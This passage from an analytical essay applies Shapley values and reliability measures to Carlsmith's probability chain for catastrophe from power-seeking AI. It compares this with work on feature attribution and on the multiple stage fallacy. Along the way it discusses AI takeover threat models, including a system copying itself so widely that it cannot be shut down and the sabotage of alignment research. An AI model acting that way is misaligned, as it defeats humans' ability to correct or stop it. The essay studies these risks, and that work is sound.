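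### Changing one conditional probability

The integral for the Shapley value uses the weaker sense of certainty, replacing one factor with 1 and leaving the other five unchanged. On Carlsmith's numbers, if the premise that humanity loses power is treated as certain, AI systems still cause trillion-dollar damage in 135 of 1,000 futures, but humanity loses power in all 135 instead of 54.

For that to be true, recovery would have to be impossible once the damage had begun. Carlsmith describes one way this might happen, in which a system has copied itself so many times that people can't destroy every copy without something as extreme as shutting down the internet. But a world where every dangerous system could do this would probably differ in other ways. If governments knew that they would get no second chance, they might take more care beforehand, and the 65% that the calculation still uses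 for high-impact failures would be too high.

Treating a conditional premise as certain never creates a contradiction, because any six numbers between 0 and 1 can serve as the conditional probabilities in a chain. A forecaster can change one without having to change another. This isn't true of unconditional probabilities. For example, a forecaster can't consistently give disempowerment a probability of 100% and the damage that must come before it a probability of 13.5%.

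The 29.5% shares for alignment difficulty and disempowerment therefore reflect Carlsmith's confidence in those two premises, not how often either is the one that fails.

### Keeping the argument's own order

Taking the premises in Carlsmith's order, we can sort futures by the first premise that fails. Of 1,000 futures, 51 end in the catastrophe and the other 949 divide as follows.

| Premise | Futures in which it is the first to fail | Share in Carlsmith's order | Share averaged over all orders |
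|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 350 | 36.9% | 15.3% |
| Incentives | 130 | 13.7% | 8.3% |
| Alignment difficulty | 312 | 32.9% | 29.5% |
| High-impact failures | 73 | 7.7% | 15.3% |
| Disempowerment | 81 | 8.6% | 29.5% |
| Catastrophe | 3 | 0.3% | 2.0% |

These shares are the successive reductions from Carlsmith's table divided by the shortfall. No future appears in two rows, and the calculation doesn't require deciding whether a later premise would have been true in a future where an earlier one failed. Averaging over all orders does require this. It assigns 28.0 points to disempowerment, although humanity suffers the damage and then keeps power in only 8.1% of futures. At least 19.9 of those points must come from futures in which an earlier premise failed.

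In 1992, Faigle and Kern proposed a version of the Shapley value for cases where some contributors must join before others. It averages only over the orders that these precedence constraints allow. *The Shapley Value and Games with Hierarchies* (Algaba and van den Brink, 2019) describes the rule. If each of Carlsmith's premises can join only after the one before it, only one of the 720 orders is left, and the average is the column for Carlsmith's order.

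Algaba and van den Brink compare this with a rule for organisations in which members need permission from everyone above them. The rule counts all 720 orders, but a member who joins early contributes nothing until its superiors have joined. For a chain of premises, this divides each reduction equally between the premise that causes it and all the earlier ones. Timelines would get 58.4% of the shortfall. The rule is a poor fit here because timelines would also get a third of the reduction for futures in which alignment turns out not to be much harder, even though APS systems are feasible in all of them.

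Machine learning researchers have also used restricted orders to divide a model's prediction among its inputs, or features. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, let the user give some orders more weight than others. The resulting values still add up to the total, but they can lack the symmetry property. Frye and colleagues see this as an advantage when one feature causes another, because the user may want to credit the cause.

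They tested the method on a neural network that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. When they put age, sex, native country and race ahead of features such as education and marital status, the value for sex rose from fairly small to the largest of all. Sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, and the credit for that no longer went to those features.

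Frye and colleagues also allow the opposite choice, with effects placed before causes. With Carlsmith's numbers, this reverses the chain and raises disempowerment's share of the shortfall from 8.6% to 60.1%. Keeping the original order but measuring the odds against the conclusion also gives 60.1%, because disempowerment adds 11.09 of the total 18.46. The probability and odds scales gave identical shares earlier only because the full Shapley average pairs every order with its reverse.

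For every future with the catastrophe there are about 18.5 without it, and timelines is the first premise to fail in 36.9% of the futures without a catastrophe. That is the right figure to use, because the premise's 2.9% share of the odds in Carlsmith's order is not the proportion of any set of futures.

The split also depends on the starting point. If every premise starts at 0% and is raised in Carlsmith's order, the catastrophe premise gets all 5.1 points because it is raised last.

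### Is Carlsmith's order the only possible one?

The order of the premises is partly fixed, because disempowerment has to come after the power-seeking that causes it. But alignment could be hard whether or not anyone has a strong incentive to build APS systems, so those two premises could come in either order.

Carlsmith's figures happen to show what would change. The 35% for alignment difficulty in his shorter version covers both strong and weak incentives. Incentives are strong in 80% of the futures where the systems are feasible, so the probability x of alignment difficulty when incentives are weak must satisfy

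0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × x = 35%,

which gives x = 15%. The figures are too rough to put much weight on that number. The shorter version also gives everything after alignment difficulty 20%, whereas the six-premise version implies at least 22.6%.

If alignment difficulty comes first, it lowers the estimate from 65% to 22.75%, a fall of 42.3 points instead of 31.2. The incentives premise then lowers it to 20.8%, a fall of about 2 points instead of 13. The 11 points that shift between the premises represent the probability of futures in which both fail. Carlsmith's order assigns them to incentives only because he mentions incentives first.

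### Learning that a premise is true

In the stronger sense, treating a premise as certain means learning that the event it describes will happen. Suppose we learn from a reliable source that AI systems will disempower humanity, and suppose this can only happen if the first four premises are true. The estimate rises to 95%, because the only remaining question is whether the disempowerment is a catastrophe. Learning afterwards that APS systems are feasible would not change the estimate.

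For any set of premises that someone learns are true, only the latest one in the chain matters, because it implies all the earlier ones. The "airport game" has the same structure. A runway must be long enough for the largest aircraft that uses it, so the cost for any group of aircraft is the cost for its largest member. In *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (1973), Littlechild and Owen showed that a rule already proposed for landing charges gives the Shapley value of this game. The rule divides the cost of each stretch of runway equally among the aircraft that need it.

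Suppose four aircraft need runways costing 8, 11, 13 and 18. All four split the first 8 equally, so the first aircraft's share is 2. The other three split the next 3, which brings the second's share to 3. The last two split the next 2, which brings the third's share to 4. Only the fourth needs the final 5, so its share is 9. *Fair Ride Allocation on a Line* (2020) applies the same rule to passengers in a shared taxi, who split the cost of each part of the journey with whoever is still in the car.

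On the log scale, learning all six of Carlsmith's premises doubles the estimate 4.28 times, from 5.1% to 100%. Alignment difficulty, the third premise, accounts for 1.32 of those doublings. Learning a premise adds its own doublings and those of all earlier premises, unless they have already been counted. If the premises are learned in random order, whichever of the last four comes first therefore adds the 1.32 doublings for alignment difficulty. Each of the four is equally likely to come first, so each is credited with a quarter of them.

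Alignment difficulty's value is therefore a sixth of the stretch for timelines, a fifth of the one for incentives and a quarter of its own:

0.62/6 + 0.32/5 + 1.32/4 = 0.50 doublings,

which is 11.6% of 4.28.

| Premise | Its own stretch, in doublings | Number of premises sharing it | Shapley value, in doublings | Log share | Share on the probability scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 0.62 | 6 | 0.10 | 2.4% | 0.5% |
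| Incentives | 0.32 | 5 | 0.17 | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Alignment difficulty | 1.32 | 4 | 0.50 | 11.6% | 4.8% |
| High-impact failures | 0.62 | 3 | 0.71 | 16.5% | 9.5% |
| Disempowerment | 1.32 | 2 | 1.37 | 31.9% | 39.5% |
| Catastrophe | 0.07 | 1 | 1.44 | 33.6% | 44.8% |

The last column uses the same rule, with stretches measured in percentage points. The longest stretch is 57 points, from 38%, the estimate if the first four premises are true, to 95%, the estimate if disempowerment also occurs.

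Catastrophe now has the largest share. It had the smallest, a log share of 1.7%, when the calculation changed only its conditional probability. A later premise can never have a smaller share than an earlier one here, because learning that the later premise is true provides at least as much information. Even if Carlsmith had given catastrophe 100%, it would still tie with disempowerment for the largest share, at 32.5% each, so its rank doesn't depend on doubts about whether disempowerment would be bad.

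### The same dispute in machine learning

Researchers who use the Shapley value to explain predictions have disagreed about a similar choice. To find the total for a subset of features, they need the model's output when it has only those features, so they have to fill in the rest. They can infer the missing features from the known ones, or draw them from their usual distribution and ignore any connection between the two groups.

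Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for ignoring the connection between inputs when filling in a missing one. In their simplest example, a model copies its first input and ignores its second. Both inputs are 0 or 1, and in the data they are always equal. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is half a unit above its average. If the known input is used to infer the missing one, either input is enough to reveal the output, so each gets a quarter of a unit of credit, even though the model never uses the second. If the connection is ignored, the first input gets the whole half unit.

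Janzing and colleagues explain the difference with a distinction from the study of causation. Observing that an input has a certain value is evidence about the other inputs, whereas setting it to that value is not. They argue that an explanation of a model should set inputs, because the inputs cause its output. The developers of SHAP, a popular software package for these explanations, had proposed the version based on observing inputs and used the version based on setting them only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was the correct version and that attempts to "improve" it were a mistake.

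The problem also occurs with real data. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a simple model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten features, of which it used only three. The version of the Shapley value based on observing also gave credit to the other seven. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that Shapley's uniqueness theorem can't justify any particular explanation, because researchers can apply the same rule to many different totals. They prefer to give each missing feature a fixed baseline value. If the baseline is certainty, this is the same as changing Carlsmith's conditional probabilities one at a time.

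Frye and colleagues object that setting features independently can produce impossible people, such as a husband who has never married, and that a model's output for such a person may mean very little. This objection is serious for census data but weaker for Carlsmith's estimate, because his inputs are conditional probabilities and every combination of them is possible.

Setting an input to a formula is different from changing something in the world, where one change can lead to others. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) accounts for this by including a feature's indirect effects through the features it influences. The method needs information that the data alone may not provide, so users of *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, have to supply a causal ordering of the features, which can be partial, and say which groups of features are confounded, meaning that they have a common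 cause outside the model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still treats the observational and interventional versions as separate, with different properties.

The alignment difficulty premise in Carlsmith's argument illustrates the distinction. Suppose someone sabotaged alignment research so thoroughly that the premise was sure to be true whenever people had the means and the incentive to build APS systems. The sabotage would give no reason to expect those systems sooner, so only the conditional probability would change, and the estimate would rise to 12.8%. If someone instead learned that the premise was true, together with the two before it, the estimate would rise to 24.7%. The 12.8% figure is appropriate for the effect of an action, provided that the action leaves the other conditional probabilities unchanged, and the 24.7% figure is appropriate for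 the effect of news.

### When one safeguard depends on another

The same issue arises for the four routes to survival that Cappelen and colleagues describe, because each matters only if the earlier ones have failed. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that this makes it easy to underestimate the risk. He imagines being stranded on an island that boats from two companies might reach. If the second company might hear about you only from the first company's boat, then the first company's failure to send one makes rescue by the second less likely.

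Grossi starts with the moderate optimist, who gives every route a 50% chance of success and so puts the chance of doom at 6.25%. He notes that people will probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. If half of oversight's 50% chance of success comes from such methods, that chance falls to 25% when alignment fails. Oversight then fails 75% of the time, and the chance of doom rises to 9.375%. Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%. Banning powerful AI is also a crude form of oversight. If a third of oversight's chance of success comes from a ban and a third from aligned AI, a third of the original 50% remains when both fail, and the chance of doom rises to 10.4%.

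Grossi accepts that the formula is correct but objects to the numbers people put into it. But the 50% for oversight was supposed to be conditional on alignment having already failed, so someone who took that condition seriously has nothing to correct. His argument applies to people who chose 50% without really imagining that failure, which is the first of the biases Carlsmith warned about.

His figures also don't quite fit together. He assumes that oversight by AI always works if alignment succeeds and never works if it fails. Its probability would then be the same as alignment's, 50%, and not the 25% that he uses. One way to get his 9.375% is to suppose that AI-based oversight works in half of the cases where alignment succeeds, and that other methods work in a further quarter of cases whether alignment succeeds or not. Assuming that both plateaus have failed, the probabilities are then:

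| | Oversight works | Oversight fails |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment works | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Alignment fails | 12.5% | 37.5% |

Whichever route, alignment or oversight, comes first in the chain has a 50% chance of failing, and the other then has a 75% chance. The product is the same in either order, but on the log scale the first route accounts for 29.3% of the fall from certainty and the second for 12.2%. So order matters even on the log scale if the conditional probabilities change with it. Averaging the two orders gives each route 20.7%.

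The bottom row is open to dispute. In their replies to other critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept "scalable oversight", in which people use weaker AI systems they trust to check stronger ones, as a form of oversight. If it works, aligned systems could catch a misaligned one, so AI-based oversight would still have some chance when alignment fails for the most powerful systems.

Grossi gives another example that a table of successes and failures cannot capture. After an alarming accident, governments try to ban research on powerful AI and funding dries up. Someone builds a powerful system anyway, mostly by letting it improve itself, and people are less able to oversee it because their own research has fallen behind. This counts as a failed ban, as it would if nobody had tried one, but oversight is now less likely to work. Someone who treats the failure of a ban as certain therefore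 also has to say how it failed.

### The probabilities a forecaster would have to state

Six premises that can each be true or false have 64 combinations, so a complete set of beliefs about them requires 63 probabilities, and the 64th follows because they all add up to 100%. Carlsmith's six figures would be enough if every premise counted as false whenever an earlier one was false. Only seven combinations would then be possible, and the airport game would correctly describe the effect of learning that a premise is true.

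Carlsmith's wording supports this for most of the chain of premises. High-impact failures require APS systems, disempowerment requires high-impact failures, and catastrophe requires disempowerment. The exceptions are the premises about incentives and alignment difficulty, since he allows for catastrophes in which one or the other is false.

To allow for these exceptions, a forecaster needs 16 probabilities. One is for timelines, and three are for the combinations of strong or weak incentives with hard or easy alignment. The other twelve are the chances, under each of the four combinations, of high-impact failures, of disempowerment given those failures, and of catastrophe given disempowerment. Carlsmith's six figures and the 35% from his shorter version provide seven of the 16. The missing nine are the chances of those three events when only incentives are weak, when only alignment is easy,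 and when both are true.

With those nine numbers, a forecaster could calculate how much learning of humanity's disempowerment should raise the probability that incentives were strong and alignment was hard. The airport game sets both at 100%, and its 33.6% share for catastrophe depends on that assumption.

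## Splitting and merging premises, and routes that bypass them

Carlsmith made his case with six premises, but he could have made the same case with four or sixteen. If the new probabilities still multiply to 5.1%, the estimated risk stays the same, but the premises' Shapley shares can change by an amount that depends on the starting point and the scale.

### Merging the last three premises

Multiplying the probabilities of high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe gives 24.7%, so a single premise with that probability could replace all three. The table shows the shares before and after the merger.

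| Premise | From falsehood | From certainty, probability scale | From certainty, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 16.7% → 25% | 15.3% → 16.3% | 14.5% → 14.5% |
| Incentives | 16.7% → 25% | 8.3% → 8.8% | 7.5% → 7.5% |
| Alignment difficulty | 16.7% → 25% | 29.5% → 31.4% | 30.9% → 30.9% |
| The last three together | 50% → 25% | 46.8% → 43.5% | 47.1% → 47.1% |

If the baseline treats every premise as false, the shares depend only on the number of premises, so merging the last three halves their combined share. If the baseline instead treats every premise as certain, the merger changes the shares by a few points on the probability scale. It doesn't change them on the log scale, because the merged premise halves the probability as many times as its parts did together.

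On the probability scale, merging premises never increases their combined share and splitting a premise never reduces it, because the Shapley value divides the blame for each failure equally among the false premises. Suppose the only false premises are timelines, high-impact failures and disempowerment. With six premises, the last two together are assigned two thirds of the blame. After the merger they count as one false premise and are assigned half.

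The merger also changes the ranking. Alignment difficulty was tied with disempowerment for first place, but now the merged premise is well ahead of it on both scales.

### Splitting alignment difficulty

Splitting a premise can lower its rank even on the log scale. Suppose Carlsmith had split alignment difficulty into two premises at 63.2% each, which multiply to 40%. Each half would have a log share of 15.4%, and disempowerment, at 30.9%, would rank first alone. If he had split it into eighteen equal premises of about 95%, each would rank below catastrophe, the least important premise in the original list.

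At a workshop on a software model of Carlsmith's argument, several participants proposed splitting this premise to separate the likelihood that someone builds misaligned APS systems from the difficulty of building aligned ones. Carlsmith's 40% combines doubt about how hard alignment is with doubt about how often a misaligned system will look attractive to deploy. If he had given these 50% and 80%, their log shares would be 23.3% and 7.5%. But he gave no separate figures, so the 30.9% share covers both doubts.

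### What happens when people estimate again

Rewriting an argument preserves the log shares only if the new probabilities multiply to the old ones. People usually estimate each new premise afresh when they rewrite an argument, so the products may differ. Carlsmith's appendix includes a three-premise version of his argument, which he added to check whether the number of premises was affecting his answer.

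| Premise | Probability | Log share | Share on the probability scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 13.9% | 16.4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 35% | 34.0% | 35.3% |
| Catastrophe follows | 20% | 52.1% | 48.3% |

The product is 4.55%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%, as he does the 5.14% from six premises. If he had merged his old figures by combining incentives with alignment difficulty, the log shares would have been 14.5%, 38.4% and 47.1%. His new figures shift about five percentage points from the middle premise to the last. The similarity of the two totals is weak evidence that the number of premises doesn't matter, because he tried to keep his probabilities consistent and was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

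In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to a 77% risk. He guessed that the longer, six-premise version would give him a lower number, and checked by choosing figures for it off the cuff, without trying to make the two answers match. He chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%.

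His log share for timelines drops from 61% to 44% between the two versions, although he gave that premise 85% both times. He gave alignment difficulty 95% in one version and 90% in the other, even though the claim and its conditions are effectively the same in both. Assuming strong incentives adds nothing, because he gave incentives 100%. This close to certainty, a five-point difference doubles a premise's contribution in halvings.

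### The multiple stage fallacy

Soares blamed the drop he expected on the multiple stage fallacy, a term his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had coined. Kokotajlo gave the same explanation when the product of his own probabilities came out too low.

The standard example, given in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 he listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and concluded that his overall chance was at most about 2%. By late March Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put the nomination at 75%. *Multiple stage fallacy* concedes that a low estimate in August may have been reasonable, but argues that Silver should have expected Trump to be a strong favourite in the last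 two stages if he passed the first four.

In the original wording, which Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes, Yudkowsky puts this failure to update "first and foremost". It makes the later probabilities too low, and so makes the later premises' shares of the shortfall too large. Arbital suggests 80% and 90% as figures for Trump's last two stages that would fit the markets. With those in place of 50% and 50%, Silver's estimate would have been 4.5%, and the combined log share of the last two stages would have been 11% instead of 33%. (Those markets also reflected everything else that bettors had learned by March, so the comparison is a little unfair to him.)

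Carlsmith may have made the same mistake with disempowerment. Soares argued that an AI system able to do a trillion dollars of damage, but not to kill everyone, would have to fall within a narrow range of capability. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic and had been thinking about revising the premise to tie the two outcomes more closely. Raising the premise's probability from 40% to 80% would have doubled the estimate to 10.3%. The premise's log share would have fallen from 30.9% to 9.8%, and the share for alignment difficulty would have risen to 40.3%.

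The reluctance to give very high probabilities distorts the shares differently. Soares points out that "reasonable uncertainty" about each of n steps pushes the answer towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. He found it suspicious that Carlsmith's 5% lies between those figures. Pushing every premise towards 50% makes the shares more equal and exaggerates the shares of premises that should be almost certain. If the right figure for incentives were 98% instead of 80%, its log share would fall from 7.5% to 0.7%. Neither bias affects the equal shares from falsehood.

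The remaining error in Yudkowsky's list is overlooking other ways to reach the outcome. Trump never had to win a fight at the convention, Silver's sixth stage, because he arrived with enough delegates.

### Is it a fallacy?

Some defenders of the method answer that the chain rule is true, which is correct and which nobody in the dispute denies. Critics object that people supply bad inputs, so they have to challenge particular numbers rather than just point out that an estimate has six stages.

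Carlsmith replies that arguments have a "true conjunctiveness" that a good list of premises should bring out. The claim that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them requires several unlikely events, and a forecaster who refuses to separate them will overestimate its probability. Compressing an argument into very few premises can hide such requirements. If a common cause links several premises, Carlsmith would make that cause a separate premise. In the Trump example, that premise might have been that he was an unusually effective campaigner, though a forecaster would still have to allow for him winning without being one.

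He also denies that a list of three premises is artificially long. AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. He thinks a reasonable person can doubt each of these for largely separate reasons. Soares agrees that some arguments are conjunctive by nature, but he sees no sign in the report that Carlsmith raised his later probabilities as much as the earlier premises required.

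If Carlsmith is right that arguments divide naturally at certain points, there may be a natural list of premises to calculate shares for. But his proposal for handling common causes would change that list. For example, replacing "disempowerment" with "governments respond badly to AI accidents" would give different and possibly more useful shares.

### The dispute over a five-stage estimate

The same argument arose again over a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The reviewer, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, listed five ways humanity might escape destruction by superintelligent AI and gave each a probability of working if the others had failed.

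| Way out | Chance that it works | Log share | Share on the probability scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds such systems | 10% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 33.0% | 31.6% |
| Better alignment methods succeed | 70% | 33.0% | 31.6% |
| A near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 25.1% | 25.8% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 6.1% | 7.4% |

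Multiplying the chances of failure gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, accused him of all three errors in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*.

Bentham's Bulldog had already addressed the fallacy. He said that he was explicitly assuming the failure of the other stages, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. He thought Silver's case was different because a candidate who wins the early stages is very likely to win the later ones, whereas misaligned AI might still be fixable.

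Harms thinks Bentham's Bulldog states the condition that ordinary training has failed, but doesn't respect it when estimating the chance that better alignment methods will work. Bentham's Bulldog is optimistic about those methods partly because reinforcement learning can shape an AI's drives. But ordinary training includes reinforcement learning, so this stage already assumes that it did not work. Harms asks why the two alignment stages are separate, and suggests a single stage with a 91% chance of success.

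Merging the two stages does not by itself change the 2.6% estimate, because the merged premise gets the product of their probabilities, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Their combined share stays at 65.9% on the log scale but falls from 63.3% to 57.3% on the probability scale. The overlap between the reasons for the two stages matters more. If removing that overlap cut the second stage's chance of success from 70% to 40%, the risk would double to 5.2%, and that stage's log share would fall from 33.0% to 17.3%.

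Harms also objects to taking "the outside view" on each step, meaning a general allowance for uncertainty. He imagines a forecaster who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, which implies a 63% chance of destruction over the century. Allowing for uncertainty at each step can therefore support pessimism as easily as optimism, depending on whether survival or destruction is the outcome that requires many steps.

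His list of missing routes includes deliberate misuse, a single rogue system in a world of mostly aligned ones, and a gradual loss of human control through competition. Bentham's Bulldog had set misuse aside and put its risk at about 8%, three times his figure for misalignment. If the two risks don't overlap, his five stages cover only about a quarter of their combined total.

### Routes that bypass Carlsmith's premises

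Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. Let r be the probability of such a catastrophe when at least one premise is false. The total risk is then

r + (1 − r) × P,

where P is the product of the six. With r at 2%, this is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0514, or 7.0%.

Starting from certainty, the shares on the probability scale stay exactly the same, because the extra route shrinks every change to 98% of its previous size. On the log scale, the simple rule breaks down. Group the first three premises, at 20.8%, and the last three, at 24.7%:

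| | Without the extra route | With the extra route |
|---|---|---|
| First three premises alone | 2.27 halvings | 2.16 halvings |
| Last three premises alone | 2.02 halvings | 1.93 halvings |
| Sum of the separate effects | 4.28 halvings | 4.09 halvings |
| Actual fall from certainty | 4.28 halvings | 3.83 halvings |

Taking logarithms removes interaction only when the estimate is a pure product, so adding the extra route makes each group's effect depend on the order again. Averaging the two orders gives 2.03 and 1.80 halvings, or shares of 53.0% and 47.0%. These are almost the same as the log shares without the extra route, 52.9% and 47.1%.

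A bypass has a larger effect on the claim that every premise is necessary. If any one of the six were false, the risk would fall from 7.0% to 2.0% instead of to zero. That 2.0% would remain even with every premise at 0%, so the log scale now has a finite starting point. The risk rises 1.8 doublings from 2.0% to 7.0%, and each premise gets a sixth of that rise.

That calculation assumes the leftover risk is the same whichever premise fails, which is unlikely. As Carlsmith acknowledges in his replies to Soares, a catastrophe could most easily still happen if the premise about strong incentives or the one about hard alignment were false.

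Suppose the total risk is 7%, and that it would be 2% if incentives or alignment difficulty were false and zero if any of the other four premises were false. Starting from falsehood, the first 2 points require only those other four premises, so each of the four gets half a point. The remaining 5 points require all six premises, which adds 0.83 points to each. The four necessary premises therefore each get 19.0% of the total risk, while incentives and alignment difficulty each get 11.9%. Alignment difficulty has one of the two smallest shares here, although it has one of the two largest when starting from certainty.

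The size of the bypass is disputed. Soares expects some extra risk from accidental deployment and from "weird and surprising" violations of Carlsmith's conditions. Carlsmith doubts that such cases account for close to half of the risk. Lifland's figures for the six premises give 30%. He put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%, but this estimate also includes catastrophes that don't come from power-seeking.

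### Starting from survival instead

Soares argues that adding a few percentage points for other routes doesn't fix the main problem, which is that catastrophe needs six things to happen while survival needs only one of them not to. He thinks Carlsmith's positively worded versions don't help because they keep this structure, in which moderate doubt about each step pushes the chance of survival towards 63 in 64. Soares wants forecasters to compare their estimate with one in which survival needs several things to go right.

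He supposes, for example, that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture that takes alignment seriously. Someone "virtuously uncertain" might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. These are not his own figures. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Carlsmith's structure with that of a 2022 post by Soares, in which any one of several conditions is enough to cause a catastrophe.

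Listing conditions for survival instead of conditions for disaster also changes whether the Shapley value gives them equal shares of the risk. In Carlsmith's version the risk is the product of the premises' probabilities, and dividing it from a baseline where every premise is false gives each premise an equal share. In Soares's example the risk is one minus the product, and the shares are unequal. Lack of time accounts for 45.7% of the 77.5% risk, a poor research culture for 34.4% and a hard alignment problem for 19.9%. Two people could therefore agree on the total risk and still disagree about whether it has a largest part, only because one listed conditions for disaster and the other conditions for survival.

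Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival strictly requires all three conditions. A mediocre research community might solve an easy problem, and humanity might survive with less than 20 years' notice. The list leaves out these routes to survival, so it has the same bypass problem.

In his review, Lifland compared the future to a board game, where players aim for positions from which they are likely to win. Carlsmith's premises concern whether some set of AI systems will disempower humanity. Lifland would instead ask how likely the world is to reach a stable state where nobody deploys such systems. Reaching one could be very hard with many developers, which might justify giving the premises probabilities that feel overconfident. Carlsmith agreed that such a state matters but thought a broader focus on good outcomes would bring in too much else, including misuse and risks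 unrelated to AI.

Harms applied the same reversal to one stage of the five-stage estimate. For a near miss to save humanity, an AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. At 80% each, the chance of being saved this way is 33% instead of 60%, and the overall risk rises from 2.6% to 4.4%. A commenter on his post objected that if doom requires many things, the failure of any one of them is enough for survival. This is logically correct, but it doesn't answer Harms's argument, because each way of escaping can have several requirements of its own.

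### A tree of separate scenarios

Neither structure has to apply to the whole estimate. In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people entering the field, published an interactive tree that adds up the risk from mutually exclusive scenarios. The first branch separates worlds where AI makes an existential catastrophe more likely from worlds where it doesn't. Later branches divide scenarios by whether the danger comes mainly from one dominant AI or from several, whether a dominant AI has a working model of the catastrophe, and whether it expects its actions to cause it.

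For each scenario, users enter its probability and the chance of catastrophe if it occurs. Suppose one dominant AI is 60% likely and brings a 10% risk, while several AIs are 40% likely and bring a 5% risk. The scenarios contribute 6 and 2 percentage points to a total of 8%. If the risk in each starts at zero, these contributions don't depend on which risk is raised to the user's value first, and dividing a scenario into smaller ones leaves its total contribution unchanged. When premises are multiplied instead of added, their contributions have the same two properties on a log scale.

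The probabilities of the scenarios are harder to treat as separate contributors because they have to add up to 100%. Raising the chance of one dominant AI from 60% to 80%, for example, means lowering the chance of other scenarios. The scenarios also don't match Carlsmith's premises. His disempowerment premise counts the combined effect of all power-seeking systems, so his scenario could fall under one dominant AI or several.

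Because each question divides the possibilities completely, no route to catastrophe can fall outside the tree. Users can still forget what a branch contains when they estimate its probability. The team members reported that they had hardly considered catastrophes caused by mistake by a powerful and otherwise aligned AI until they drew the tree. After thinking about such cases, they judged them significantly more likely.

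## Sensitivity and uncertainty as rival measures of importance

A premise's Shapley share measures its contribution to the whole change from a starting point, such as certainty, to the actual estimate. Someone deciding which premise to study next may care more about the effect of small changes near the estimate, or about which probability they are least sure of. Other fields have measures for both, and these can rank Carlsmith's premises differently from the shares.

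### Changing one premise at a time

With the other five probabilities fixed, the product estimate P rises linearly with pᵢ, the probability of premise i. The slope is P/pᵢ, the product of the other five probabilities. For alignment difficulty the slope is 0.128, so raising its probability from 40% to 41% adds 0.128 percentage points to the estimate.

The slopes measure the effect of raising each premise by the same number of percentage points. If each premise is instead raised by 1% of its own value, all six tie, because the product rises by 1% in every case. Economists call the ratio of the product's percentage change to the premise's an elasticity, and it is 1 for every factor in a product.

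Another option is to imagine equally strong evidence for each premise, such as a finding twice as likely if the premise is true as if it is false. Such a finding doubles the premise's odds, which raises alignment difficulty from 40% to 57% but catastrophe only from 95% to 97%. The largest possible increase raises the premise to 100%. The table gives the effect of each change on Carlsmith's 5.1% estimate, in percentage points.

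| Premise | One point higher | 1% higher in proportion | Odds doubled | Made certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 0.079 | 0.051 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Incentives | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.128 | 0.051 | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| High-impact failures | 0.079 | 0.051 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Disempowerment | 0.128 | 0.051 | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Catastrophe | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Every change produces the same ranking as the shares from certainty, except the proportional change, which gives a tie. But the gaps between premises vary a great deal. Alignment difficulty has 2.4 times the effect of catastrophe for a one-point change, 17 times for doubled odds and 28 times for certainty.

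The gains in the last column add up to only 22.5 points, although the shortfall is 94.9. If the premises are independent, as before, 22.5% is the probability that exactly one is false. The other 72.4 points are the probability that at least two are false, in which case changing one of them isn't enough. Making both 40% premises certain would add 27.0 points, while their separate gains add up to only 15.4.

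### The same measures in reliability engineering

Engineers have ranked the parts of machines this way for decades. A series system works only if every component works, so its reliability is the product of the components' reliabilities. Carlsmith's argument has the same form, with the premises as the components and the catastrophe as the outcome in which the system works.

The slope is known as Birnbaum's measure, after Z. W. Birnbaum, who proposed it in 1969. Rausand's lecture slides, *Component Importance*, give three equivalent definitions: the slope of the system's reliability with respect to the component's, the difference in the system's reliability when the component works and when it fails, and the probability that the component is critical, meaning that the system works if and only if this component does. For alignment difficulty, the estimate is 12.8% if the premise is certain and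 zero if it is false, so the slope is 0.128.

In a series system, the least reliable component has the highest Birnbaum measure. Vatn's lecture summary *TPK4120* (2021) compares this to the saying that a chain is no stronger than its weakest link. But Rausand points out that the measure for a component doesn't depend on the component's own reliability. Carlsmith could lower the probability of the catastrophe premise from 95% to 50% without changing that premise's slope, although the slopes of the other five premises would fall by nearly half.

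Several related measures also have counterparts here:

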